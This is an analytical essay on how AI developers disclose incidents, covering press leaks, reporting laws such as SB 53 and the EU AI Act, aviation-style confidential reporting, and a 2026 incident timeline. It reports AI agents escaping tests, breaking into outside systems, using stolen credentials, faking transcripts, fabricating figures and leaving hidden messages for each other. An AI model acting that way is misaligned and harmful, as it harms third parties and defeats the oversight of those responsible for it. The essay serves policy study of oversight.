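A newspaper gains most from a story when it publishes first. Suppose the payroll story is worth 10 to the first newspaper to publish it and 2 to any other, and there is a 10% chance each day that a competitor publishes first. If the newspaper waits a week while the payroll company repairs its server, the story's expected value to it falls to about 5.8. The delay might make the public much better off, but the newspaper's calculation leaves out the harm avoided.

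Attention can also go to the wrong incidents. An agent that "escaped" makes a better headline than a monitoring failure, although other developers may most need to hear about the monitoring failure. Reporters can also benefit from the failures that produce their stories. Transformer's reporter admitted that it was "selfishly" good for him if AI companies kept ignoring whistleblowers, though probably bad for the industry.

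Editors do limit harm, as the New York Times did with the diplomatic cables. For an earlier set of secret military records, it assigned three reporters experienced with such material to help remove sensitive details, according to McCraw and Gikow. The Guardian's editor said his newspaper had published only 1% of the 58,000 files it obtained from Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about American surveillance in 2013. Editors covering an AI incident could also ask an independent specialist to check the logs.

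These checks reduce the unilateralist's curse, but competition between newspapers brings some of it back. Suppose editors turn down nine in ten mistaken leaks. If every insider gave up after one refusal, the 87% chance of a mistaken publication would fall to 18%. Sagar points out that rejected leakers tend to keep looking for a publisher. If each could try five newspapers that judged independently, the chance would rise to about 56%.

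Editors may also misjudge which details are dangerous. McCraw and Gikow describe the "mosaic theory" of intelligence, the idea that harmless facts can become harmful in combination. An article might leave out the weakness in the payroll company's server but mention the software and the date of the repair, and a skilled reader could work out the weakness from those. The theory can justify withholding almost anything, and McCraw and Gikow discuss it as a cause of over-classification. The developer usually knows best which details would help an attacker, but it also has reasons to call embarrassing details dangerous. An evaluator who had seen the logs could advise the editor on which objections were genuine, if its contract allowed it to speak to the press.

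## The case for reporting rules in place of the contest

When an editor and a developer argue about which details to print, each has a stake in the answer. Supporters of reporting laws would take most of that decision away from both. Legislators would decide in advance what a developer must report, to which authority and by when. The public would learn the reported details later, or learn only some of them.

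A rule can treat the fact of an incident differently from the technical method, which the contest in the earlier model did only by chance. A rule can also make admitting an incident look less bad, because rivals have to admit theirs. An engineer has less reason to call a newspaper if a regulator already knows. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, Institute for Law & AI, 2026) adds that developers know far more about the technology than governments do, and that evidence from real incidents could settle some of the disagreements about its dangers.

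Bickel doubted that anyone could write a clear rule about state secrets without sacrificing either privacy or public debate. A confidential report to officials preserves more privacy than a newspaper story and more public debate than total silence. But legislators still have to define an incident before they have seen the next one, which has turned out to be hard.

### Four laws, two definitions

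California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define that term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "serious incident", and a voluntary code of practice supplies some of the details. The table compares California's law, using the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with the European rules.

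| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| Trigger | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage); deception of the developer that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
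| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in 24-hour cases | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; officials may share reports with the governor, legislature, federal government and state agencies; an anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Officials must protect trade secrets; they may share information with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements |
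| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, only for developers with revenue above $500 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced a 72-hour reporting deadline, much shorter than California's, and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

None of California's triggers would apply to the payroll break-in, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. SB 53 also doesn't require the developer to tell the payroll company, so a developer could comply fully and still leave the four thousand people uninformed.

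California may change its law. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites cases of AI agents defeating their developers' security measures. He asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) put it. On 18 November the agencies recommended wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are only recommendations, so the narrow definition remains in force.

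### Did the Hugging Face breach trigger a duty to report?

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a good test of these definitions, since most people would expect a reporting law to cover that kind of event. Agents built on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this under SB 53's definition.

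Three of the four categories require physical injury or a catastrophe, and the breach caused neither. Only the deception category remains, and an incident must satisfy all three of its elements.

The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's models bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information, which looks like deceit but could also be described as using every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, a later article from the same institute, LawAI, mentions that some agents successfully faked their own transcripts, which makes this element easier to satisfy.

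The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing whether its models could carry out cyberattacks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had designed the test to see whether the models would attack a real company, so the breach arguably satisfies this element too.

Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest element to satisfy. Better hacking skills make the possible consequences of anything an agent does more serious, but so do most improvements in AI. A breach with no injuries and limited financial harm is also far less severe than 50 deaths.

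The other side has a reasonable case. SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and this incident involved both. The law also doesn't specify a baseline for judging whether the risk has increased. An agent that attacks a stranger may reveal an existing danger, and a lawyer could argue that revealing a danger doesn't increase it.

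It is also unclear whether the unreleased model counts as a "frontier model". LawAI points out that public data doesn't confirm whether OpenAI trained it with more than 10^26 operations. For models below that threshold, the law only encourages reports.

So the answer depends on what the agents intended, what the test was for and how likely a future catastrophe is. Arnold and Llerena object that SB 53 expects the developer to answer such questions before it reports anything, when a report is supposed to help officials answer them. The developer also has an interest in deciding that the incident doesn't have to be reported.

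Officials would have learned little even from a compulsory report. A report under SB 53 must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. OpenAI's voluntary account gave more detail but still left open many of the questions that Arnold and Llerena list, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the breach went unnoticed and how quickly OpenAI warned those affected.

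The European answer is closer to yes, but it takes more steps to reach. LawAI finds that only "serious harm to property" in the Act's definition could plausibly apply, and lawyers seem to read "property" as physical objects, which would exclude breaking into a server. However, the European Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model" as serious incidents. They give the example of self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of a secure environment. LawAI infers from this that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, supports the same reading because it covers breaches to which a model led "directly or indirectly", although neither the code nor the guidelines bind a court.

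The AI Act also applies mainly to models on the European market, and OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol went on sale on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement was enough to bring the incident under the Act, and that a report leaving out the internal model would have been useless. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument for reporting nothing.

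OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office. This doesn't prove that it felt obliged to, because the story was already public and it had little to lose by reporting. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with uploads that included attempts to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this. A less charitable explanation is that OpenAI reported the first breach because it was already public.

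### OpenAI's own procedure

The procedure OpenAI adopted in September 2026 has a much lower threshold than any of these laws. When an employee flags a suspected case of misalignment, safety and alignment staff establish what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether the public should hear about it. Simpler cases must be handled within six or twelve business days, while complex cases have no deadline.

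OpenAI published six cases along with the procedure. In one, a model looking up earnings figures searched for exposed access keys, used one without permission, and made up the figures when it couldn't find them. In another, models left messages for each other in a software repository during training. All six involved unreleased models or training runs, as Constantin (2026) noted in *“Not solved”*. None seems to have hurt anyone, so SB 53 would probably not have required a report on any of them. OpenAI warned that the cases do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs.

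ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes a passage in which the company called its past disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" and admitted that it had often waited to collect several cases into one report. Fixed deadlines remove some of the discretion over when to report.

OpenAI still keeps most of its discretion, though. An employee can request publication, but technical staff decide, and anyone they overrule can only appeal to senior leadership, according to Fried and Sabin. OpenAI may issue an early notice while it investigates, but it may also delay details for legal or security reasons. It told reporters that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the track for complex cases, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The breach, OpenAI's most serious incident, would therefore have had no deadline,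 even though OpenAI would have had only days to report a model that invented earnings figures.

The procedure is also voluntary, so OpenAI can revise or abandon it whenever publishing becomes too burdensome. LawAI makes this point about voluntary disclosure in general, and adds that other developers may be less willing to share. Kai Chen of OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its procedure would inform shared standards and regulation. Such rules would also help OpenAI, which now publishes embarrassing cases that its rivals can keep private.

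### What aviation shows about confidential reports

People who design reporting systems for AI often point to aviation. Since 1975 the United States has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can use it to report dangers and mistakes confidentially, including their own mistakes. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting in nine industries, write that it has received more than two million reports, which is roughly 40,000 a year. The system regularly warns the industry about hazards, and some of its information is available nowhere else.

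These figures show that people use the system and learn from it, but not how many accidents it has prevented. That number would be hard to estimate because better aircraft and training have also prevented accidents.

The aviation incident reporting system depends on people trusting it. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, chose NASA to run it, and NASA can't punish pilots. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the regulator can't use them in enforcement, with certain exceptions. The industry was also consulted early in the design, so the people expected to file reports had some say in how the system would work.

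Copying the arrangement isn't enough to get companies to take part. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar system for near misses on the railways, with NASA again as the neutral operator and the same promise of confidentiality, but only 23 of some 800 railway companies (about 3%) joined. Some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave more like airlines than like railways. The developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share information about their models. Another voluntary aviation programme relies on partnerships with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Removing names from reports also protects a pilot better than it protects an AI engineer. Thousands of pilots might have made the same landing mistake, but perhaps five people know about the payroll break-in, so their managers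 could guess who reported it.

Aviation uses compulsory reports as well as confidential, voluntary ones. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the regulator. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body that can't regulate, investigates serious accidents. The voluntary system mostly adds information about the mistakes and near misses that compulsory reporting leaves out.

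This division is central to Wei and Heim's advice. They describe a reporting system by seven choices:

- whether it is for learning or for holding someone accountable
- who reports and who receives the reports
- whether it covers safety, security or rights
- how close to harm an event must come
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- whether reporters are named, confidential or anonymous
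- what happens after a report arrives

The first choice is whether a reporting system is meant for learning or for accountability, and it affects most of the others. Learning works best with voluntary, confidential reports to a body that can't punish anyone, while accountability calls for compulsory reports to a regulator with the power to impose penalties. Few systems achieve both because fear of fines discourages reporting, so Wei and Heim suggest building a separate system for each.

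In the payroll case, the developer might have to send the regulator a short notice within days, stating that an agent had entered an outside company's server and that monitoring missed it for two days. A fuller report could follow after staff finished investigating. Wei and Heim consider such phased reporting suitable for severe AI incidents. Separately, the engineer could tell a neutral body that her team had turned off an alert because it kept giving false alarms. Other developers would learn from that detail, and she would be much less likely to mention it to someone who could fine her employer.

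### Narrow definitions, small fines and unread reports

Critics of the existing laws complain most about their scope, and the Hugging Face case supports that complaint. LawAI proposes replacing judgements about catastrophic risk with a list of observable events. The duty to report would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training. A developer would have to report when a model circumvents its controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if no one is harmed, so the payroll break-in would clearly qualify.

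A list of events also has weaknesses, because companies look for gaps in it. Wei and Heim describe state laws that required companies to report stolen data unless it was encrypted. Some companies didn't report thefts of encrypted data even when the criminals had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Companies also exploit vague definitions. When American rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, the companies denied that there were defects or that the problems concerned safety. One carmaker later recalled its vehicles for the fault it had disputed.

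LawAI would therefore let the Office of Emergency Services add categories without a new law. It would also require developers to report near misses and anything else they believe bears materially on public safety. The belief-based requirement covers unforeseen events, but a company can avoid reporting them by not forming such a belief. A lower threshold also brings more reports, and an office that receives thousands of trivial ones may miss an important one. It isn't publicly known how often agents escape their test environments, so nobody can yet tell how large this problem would be.

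Enforcement is weak as well, at least in California. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that can receive one, and only the Attorney General can sue. The European maximum is at least fifteen times as large a share of revenue. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand a technical investigation or even a follow-up report. LawAI proposes letting the office compel records and testimony, bring in outside experts and publish its findings, and requiring developers to keep the evidence for five years.

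Giving officials stronger powers could lead companies to keep worse records. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately document less if they expect their reports to be used in court. LawAI notes a related problem in SB 53, which requires large developers to send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state. A developer can limit what officials learn by assessing its risks less thoroughly. Minimum standards for monitoring and assessment would reduce both problems, but officials would then also have to check that companies met those standards.

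The regulator may also come to share the industry's interests. Wei and Heim note that aviation's voluntary programmes depend on a close relationship between the regulator and the airlines, and that similar closeness in AI may raise concerns about capture. Regulators can also want to avoid hearing about incidents, since a long list of failures makes their oversight look poor. Giving the reports to a separate body reduces this danger. California already partly divides the roles, with one office receiving the reports and the Attorney General bringing the lawsuits. But the office can pass reports to other state agencies, so developers can't treat it as neutral the way pilots treat NASA.

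Officials might also do nothing with the reports. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports and send the legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year, but it doesn't require the office to act on any particular one. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and even legislators' copies may have passages removed as trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). According to LawAI, the office also can't warn other developers exposed to the same failure. Reporting systems can also become fragmented. In American cybersecurity, Wei and Heim count at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, some of which duplicate each other.

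LawAI's proposed remedy is to let the office send confidential alerts to developers with the same weakness and publish anonymised findings promptly. Arnold and Llerena would extend warnings to vulnerable companies in general, which might include the payroll company. One of their arguments also counts against relying on confidential reports alone. After the Hugging Face breach, academics, sceptics and employees of rival developers examined the published facts and asked many of the best questions. Few of them work for a government, so they would not have seen a confidential report to a state office.

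Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers, who are legally required to report, file 90% of the reports in the American database of problems with medical products. This is some evidence that companies report more when the law requires it, but it doesn't show how many problems they leave unreported.

### Who catches a developer that stays silent?

A reporting duty has little force if nobody can find out that a developer ignored it. In the earlier example, a developer loses 10 if it discloses an incident with a harm of 10, and 16 if it hides the incident and the truth comes out. If the truth stays hidden and outsiders believe that other developers obey the law, they assume this developer noticed nothing and count 5 against it.

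Now add a fine, F, for failing to report, measured on the same scale. If q is the chance of exposure, hiding the incident costs the developer q(16 + F) + (1 − q)5 on average. Disclosure is the better choice only if

F ≥ 5/q − 11

| Chance of exposure | Smallest fine that makes disclosure worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | None |
| 1 in 4 | 9 |
| 1 in 10 | 39 |
| 1 in 20 | 89 |

The fine has to hurt the company about as much as the incident does if the chance of exposure is one in four, and nearly nine times as much if the chance is one in twenty. Legislators rarely allow fines that large, and California's are tiny, so the rule depends heavily on someone outside the company's management finding out.

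Incidents can become public without a leaker. Hugging Face announced the July breach itself, five days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause. OpenAI also adopted its September procedure after outsiders exposed an incident. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found some 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki and traced them to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a reporting framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. The episode did not fit cleanly into either of the relevant categories in the European code, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out, so the existing rules might not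 have brought it to light.

Outsiders found these incidents because the agents left traces on other people's systems. They can't see an incident that stays inside the developer, such as a model that deceives its monitors during training. The chance of exposing that kind of incident depends on auditors and insiders. California passed two laws in September 2026 to certify independent verifiers and register AI auditors, which should help if developers have to give them access. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation if they report a danger or assist a government investigation.

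Reporting laws give insiders more legal protection. An engineer who reveals a near miss often has little protection because the near miss broke no law. Once the law requires a report, failing to file one becomes a violation, and SB 53 preserves every employee's right to report violations of it under California's older whistleblower law. If the state adopted LawAI's broader definition of an incident, the payroll engineer could tell the authorities that her employer had failed to report the break-in, and the law would protect her. The state would not need to amend the whistleblower law to extend this protection.

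She would then have a safer and more useful option than calling a newspaper. Leaks to the press would matter mainly when the authorities ignored her, or when they knew about an incident and left the public or the victims uninformed for too long. In that case officials would be keeping the secret, and reporters would be trying to get it from the government, as they were when Bickel wrote.

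## Do developers withhold too much? The incidents of 2026

Protecting insiders, passing reporting laws and raising fines are all ways to deal with developers that withhold incidents. The incidents that became public in 2026 are the first substantial evidence of how often developers do so. Several dates matter for each incident, including when the company noticed it, because a company can't withhold an incident it doesn't know about.

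The table lists the main cases. Dates are in 2026 unless another year appears, and a dash stands where the date is uncertain.

| Developer and incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: six cases in training and testing | From October 2025 | — | No known victim | 16 September | OpenAI |
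| Anthropic: break-ins at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: German wiki | From May | Weeks before 4 September | Not by 9 September, according to the site's host | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Google: one case | May | — | — | September | The Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
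| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Meta: one case | July or August | — | — | By 20 September | Meta |
| OpenAI: training run | 20 September | Within minutes | — | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| Agents run by Trajectory Labs: Epoch AI's website | 20 October | — | Epoch AI noticed by itself | By 16 November | Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs |

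*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases from July and August, including Meta's, using the companies' own disclosures. Google confirmed its case only after the Wall Street Journal reported it.

The October case is unusual because the company that ran the agents had not trained them. Trajectory Labs, a research company, wanted to see what agents would do with an impossible task. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, about 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, whose maths test they had to find answers for. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this independently. Hugging Face had the same problem in July. Even when victims can announce a break-in, they often don't know whose agents were responsible.

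### Most of the delay came before the developer knew

Three of the cases have dates firm enough to separate slow detection from slow disclosure.

| | Event to discovery | Discovery to telling the victim | Discovery to public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | 1 day |
| Anthropic's earliest case | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 6 days |
| Medicare portal | About 58 days | About 26 days | About 39 days |

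The Medicare case was slow at every stage. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past blocks and reached non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. OpenAI said in a statement to reporters, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), that it had found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

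Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) compiles the rest of the timeline from OpenAI's account and other news outlets. OpenAI noticed the activity in mid-August, while reviewing older training and test records because of the Hugging Face breach. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the government agency affected. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September.

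The announcement came 97 days after the break-in. OpenAI didn't know about the break-in for about the first 58 days. For about the next 26, it knew but the Australian government didn't, and for the last 13 the government had the email but the public didn't know. Services Australia read the email the day after it arrived, told the national cyber security agency four days later, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that emails and texts show delays and worries in Canberra. The authority that received the notice therefore added its own delay, which supporters of reporting laws also have to account for.

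In all three cases, the wait before discovery was longer than the wait after it. A legal deadline that runs from when a developer becomes aware of an incident would have shortened the wait of about three months for Anthropic's first victim by at most three days.

Developers bear some of the blame for slow detection, though. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on 23 July the company began searching the records of 141,006 test runs for signs that its models had reached the internet when they should have had no connection. It stopped all its cyber tests that day. By the next day it had found six runs in which a model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. Evidence from the earliest case had been in the company's records since April, but nobody had looked for it before the July search.

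Dye's argument implies that a developer loses little by not searching its records, which may be why nobody had looked earlier. The victims of an undiscovered incident are no better off than if the developer had found it and hidden it.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before July

The nine-day figure for Hugging Face also depends on what counts as knowing. OpenAI gave its chronology in a technical report on 26 August. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, after Hugging Face announced the break-in, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether the attacker had reached its data. OpenAI began an internal investigation after a monitoring alert on 19 July, and connected the attack to its own agents the next day.

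The same report describes several earlier warnings. On or around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced the activity to a cyber test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a piece of internal software. They took the software offline, tightened the controls and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again the next day.

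These events were safety incidents in their own right. The public got the full account on 26 August, 92 days after the first warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered. That is believable of a large organisation, but it means some people at OpenAI knew in May what the company says it understood only in July.

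On 6 July, a day after finding the compromised software, OpenAI reported the weakness to JFrog, the company that makes the software. Under coordinated disclosure, OpenAI's staff had an obvious recipient for the technical method. They had no similar routine for telling other developers that agents were getting out of their tests, although that information would have helped a criminal much less than the method. Anthropic's models were reaching the internet that same spring, and Anthropic might have checked its records weeks earlier if it had heard about the events of May.

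OpenAI's first public account was prompt but selective. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the breach and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was accurate but omitted the alerts of May, June and early July. In an update a week later, the company said it had found nothing else as severe, only a small number of cases in which its models had used other people's exposed credentials. It learned of the Medicare case about two weeks after that.

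OpenAI commissioned two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July in their 91-page analysis (Fortune, 2026). That period includes the attack but not the earlier warnings or the days in which OpenAI worked out what had happened. The omitted periods matter most for judging how openly OpenAI behaved.

### What made them speak

Every pre-July case in the table became public after Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It was a fairly ordinary breach notice, and Hugging Face did not yet know which AI model had attacked it. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its own review, and OpenAI found the Medicare break-in while following up on the same event.

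The Nightingale researchers found the wiki case in late August and shared their report with Reuters. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* added information that only insiders could supply. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had known for weeks, and four people said that attempts to investigate such activity more widely had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It acknowledged the episode on 5 September, the day after the story ran.

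Eleven days later OpenAI published its six cases along with its new reporting procedure. The earliest dated from October 2025, according to Fried and Sabin, so the public learned of it more than ten months later. In a passage that Constantin quotes, the company argued that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves". No law seems to have required OpenAI to publish these cases, but the timing suggests the decision was not spontaneous.

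By contrast, OpenAI quickly disclosed the event of 20 September, when an agent in a training run got out of its test environment and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI had made it public by 25 September, the Press Trust of India reported. California's attorney general later alleged that OpenAI's monitoring caught the agent within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. In the summer, detection had taken weeks. One event is limited evidence, but faster detection and disclosure are what one would expect from a company that had started watching its agents and knew that others were watching too.

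Reporting laws played little part in these disclosures. Arnold and Llerena concluded that even the Hugging Face breach arguably fell outside state law. Where it is clear what prompted a disclosure, it was a victim, a rival's example, outside researchers or the press.

Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence against the view that developers hide whatever they can. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. In the most serious case, the AI model had got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. A developer in Dye's model would have kept quiet about such an incident, but Anthropic published within six days of finding it.

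Anthropic had reasons to publish that the model leaves out. Once it had warned the victims, any of them could have gone to the press. OpenAI had also just received the worst of the press coverage, which probably reduced the penalty for disclosure. Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment, whereas its own had found an open connection. A developer that discovers the industry's first serious incident has no earlier one to compare it with. Even so, many companies in Anthropic's position would have told only the victims.

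### The reasons for waiting

OpenAI said the Medicare delay occurred because it wanted to complete its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account. It has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, noted that the email OpenAI sent after 26 days was five paragraphs long. Earlier that month, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and says Altman didn't mention the breach.

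In July OpenAI didn't wait for a complete account. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and the next day it published findings that it called preliminary, to help others defend themselves. But Hugging Face had already gone public by then, so OpenAI had very little to gain from keeping quiet, whereas in August nobody in Australia suspected anything. Another, kinder explanation for the difference is that OpenAI's staff had one main victim to call in July and a backlog by August.

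OpenAI's reason for staying silent about the wiki was that the episode looked like a research finding, not a security incident. The Next Web thought the distinction was real, because the Hugging Face breach affected another company's security and so set off the usual security response. When Reuters asked about the wiki, OpenAI also replied that the episode had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so didn't belong in a report on that breach.

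This explains which department handled the case, but not why nobody told the people who ran the site. When a moderator started deleting the agents' pages in June, the agents made backup copies. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the site, told Reuters in September that OpenAI had not been in touch and that the operator had spent hours cleaning up. OpenAI didn't directly answer when asked whether it was contacting site owners.

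An email to the operator would have revealed no dangerous method or trade secret, and would have caused OpenAI only some embarrassment. This is the clearest case of over-classification in the table, even though the damage was small. The 26 days in the Medicare case are a second example, since OpenAI no longer defends them.

Some of the withholding was reasonable, because readers can learn why these incidents happened without knowing who the victims were. Anthropic didn't name the three organisations, and OpenAI referred to one affected company only as "Organization 1". Anthropic also held back most of the transcripts of its models' actions to protect the organisations, but it was discussing a review in which METR would have access to all of the transcripts. The three days Anthropic took to contact the organisations included a weekend. That explains the delay but does little to excuse it,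 because the company already knew that its model had taken credentials.

### Incidents that never came out

A table of disclosed incidents can't show how many incidents developers kept quiet about. The nearest thing to direct evidence is the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, after telling investigators that more than 80 had occurred. If both numbers are right, OpenAI had publicly reported at most a third of the incidents.

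No court has tested these claims, and the 80 incidents may not all have been successful attacks. According to Inc. Russia, California also says that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations that its agents had entered their systems, in some cases reaching employees' personal data, and that most of these episodes had stayed out of public view. If so, OpenAI often told the people who most urgently needed to know and left out everyone else. That is much better than telling nobody, but the other developers and the lawmakers who could have learned from several dozen intrusions didn't know there was a pattern.

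OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had added safeguards and published technical reports. He also objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a risk the whole industry faces, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. If he is right about the industry, other developers probably have undisclosed incidents too.

Statisticians have a method for estimating what nobody has counted, which biologists use on fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch carries the mark. Two overlapping lists of incidents can serve the same purpose. Suppose that developers have disclosed 20 incidents and outsiders have found 8 by themselves, and that 4 incidents are on both lists. Half of what the outsiders found was on the developers' list. If the outsiders' finds are a fair sample of all incidents,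 the developers have disclosed half of the total, which must therefore be

20 × 8 / 4 = 40

Together, the two lists contain 24 different incidents, so 16 would still be hidden. These numbers are invented, and there are good reasons not to replace them with real ones.

The estimate requires the two lists to be independent, but in 2026 incidents on each list led to additions to the other. Suppose that two of the four shared incidents reached the developers' list only because outsiders had exposed them, as happened with the wiki. Without the outsiders, developers would have disclosed 18 incidents and the overlap would be 2, so the estimate becomes 18 × 8 / 2, or 72. Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Researchers and reporters want news, so they may skip cases that a developer has already announced. If they skipped four such cases that they would otherwise have found, the figures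 should be 12 finds and an overlap of 8, and the estimate falls to 30.

The method also assumes that every incident has the same chance of appearing on the outsiders' list, but outsiders can't find incidents that stay inside a company. Suppose 8 of the developers' 20 incidents stayed inside. Only the other 12 could also be among the 8 that outsiders found, so the estimate for incidents that leave traces outside is 12 × 8 / 4, or 24. Internal incidents can appear only on the developers' list, so the most anyone can conclude is that there were at least 8.

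Matching the lists is difficult. The OECD's online monitor of AI incidents has two entries for the wiki, both with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to the spring of 2024. The activity began in May 2026. Anyone matching cases by date would count three separate incidents and find no overlap between the lists.

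The small numbers also make the estimate less reliable. Even if there were 40 incidents and every assumption held, the overlap would be exactly 4 only about 31% of the time. An overlap of 3 would give an estimate of 53 incidents, and an overlap of 5 would give 32.

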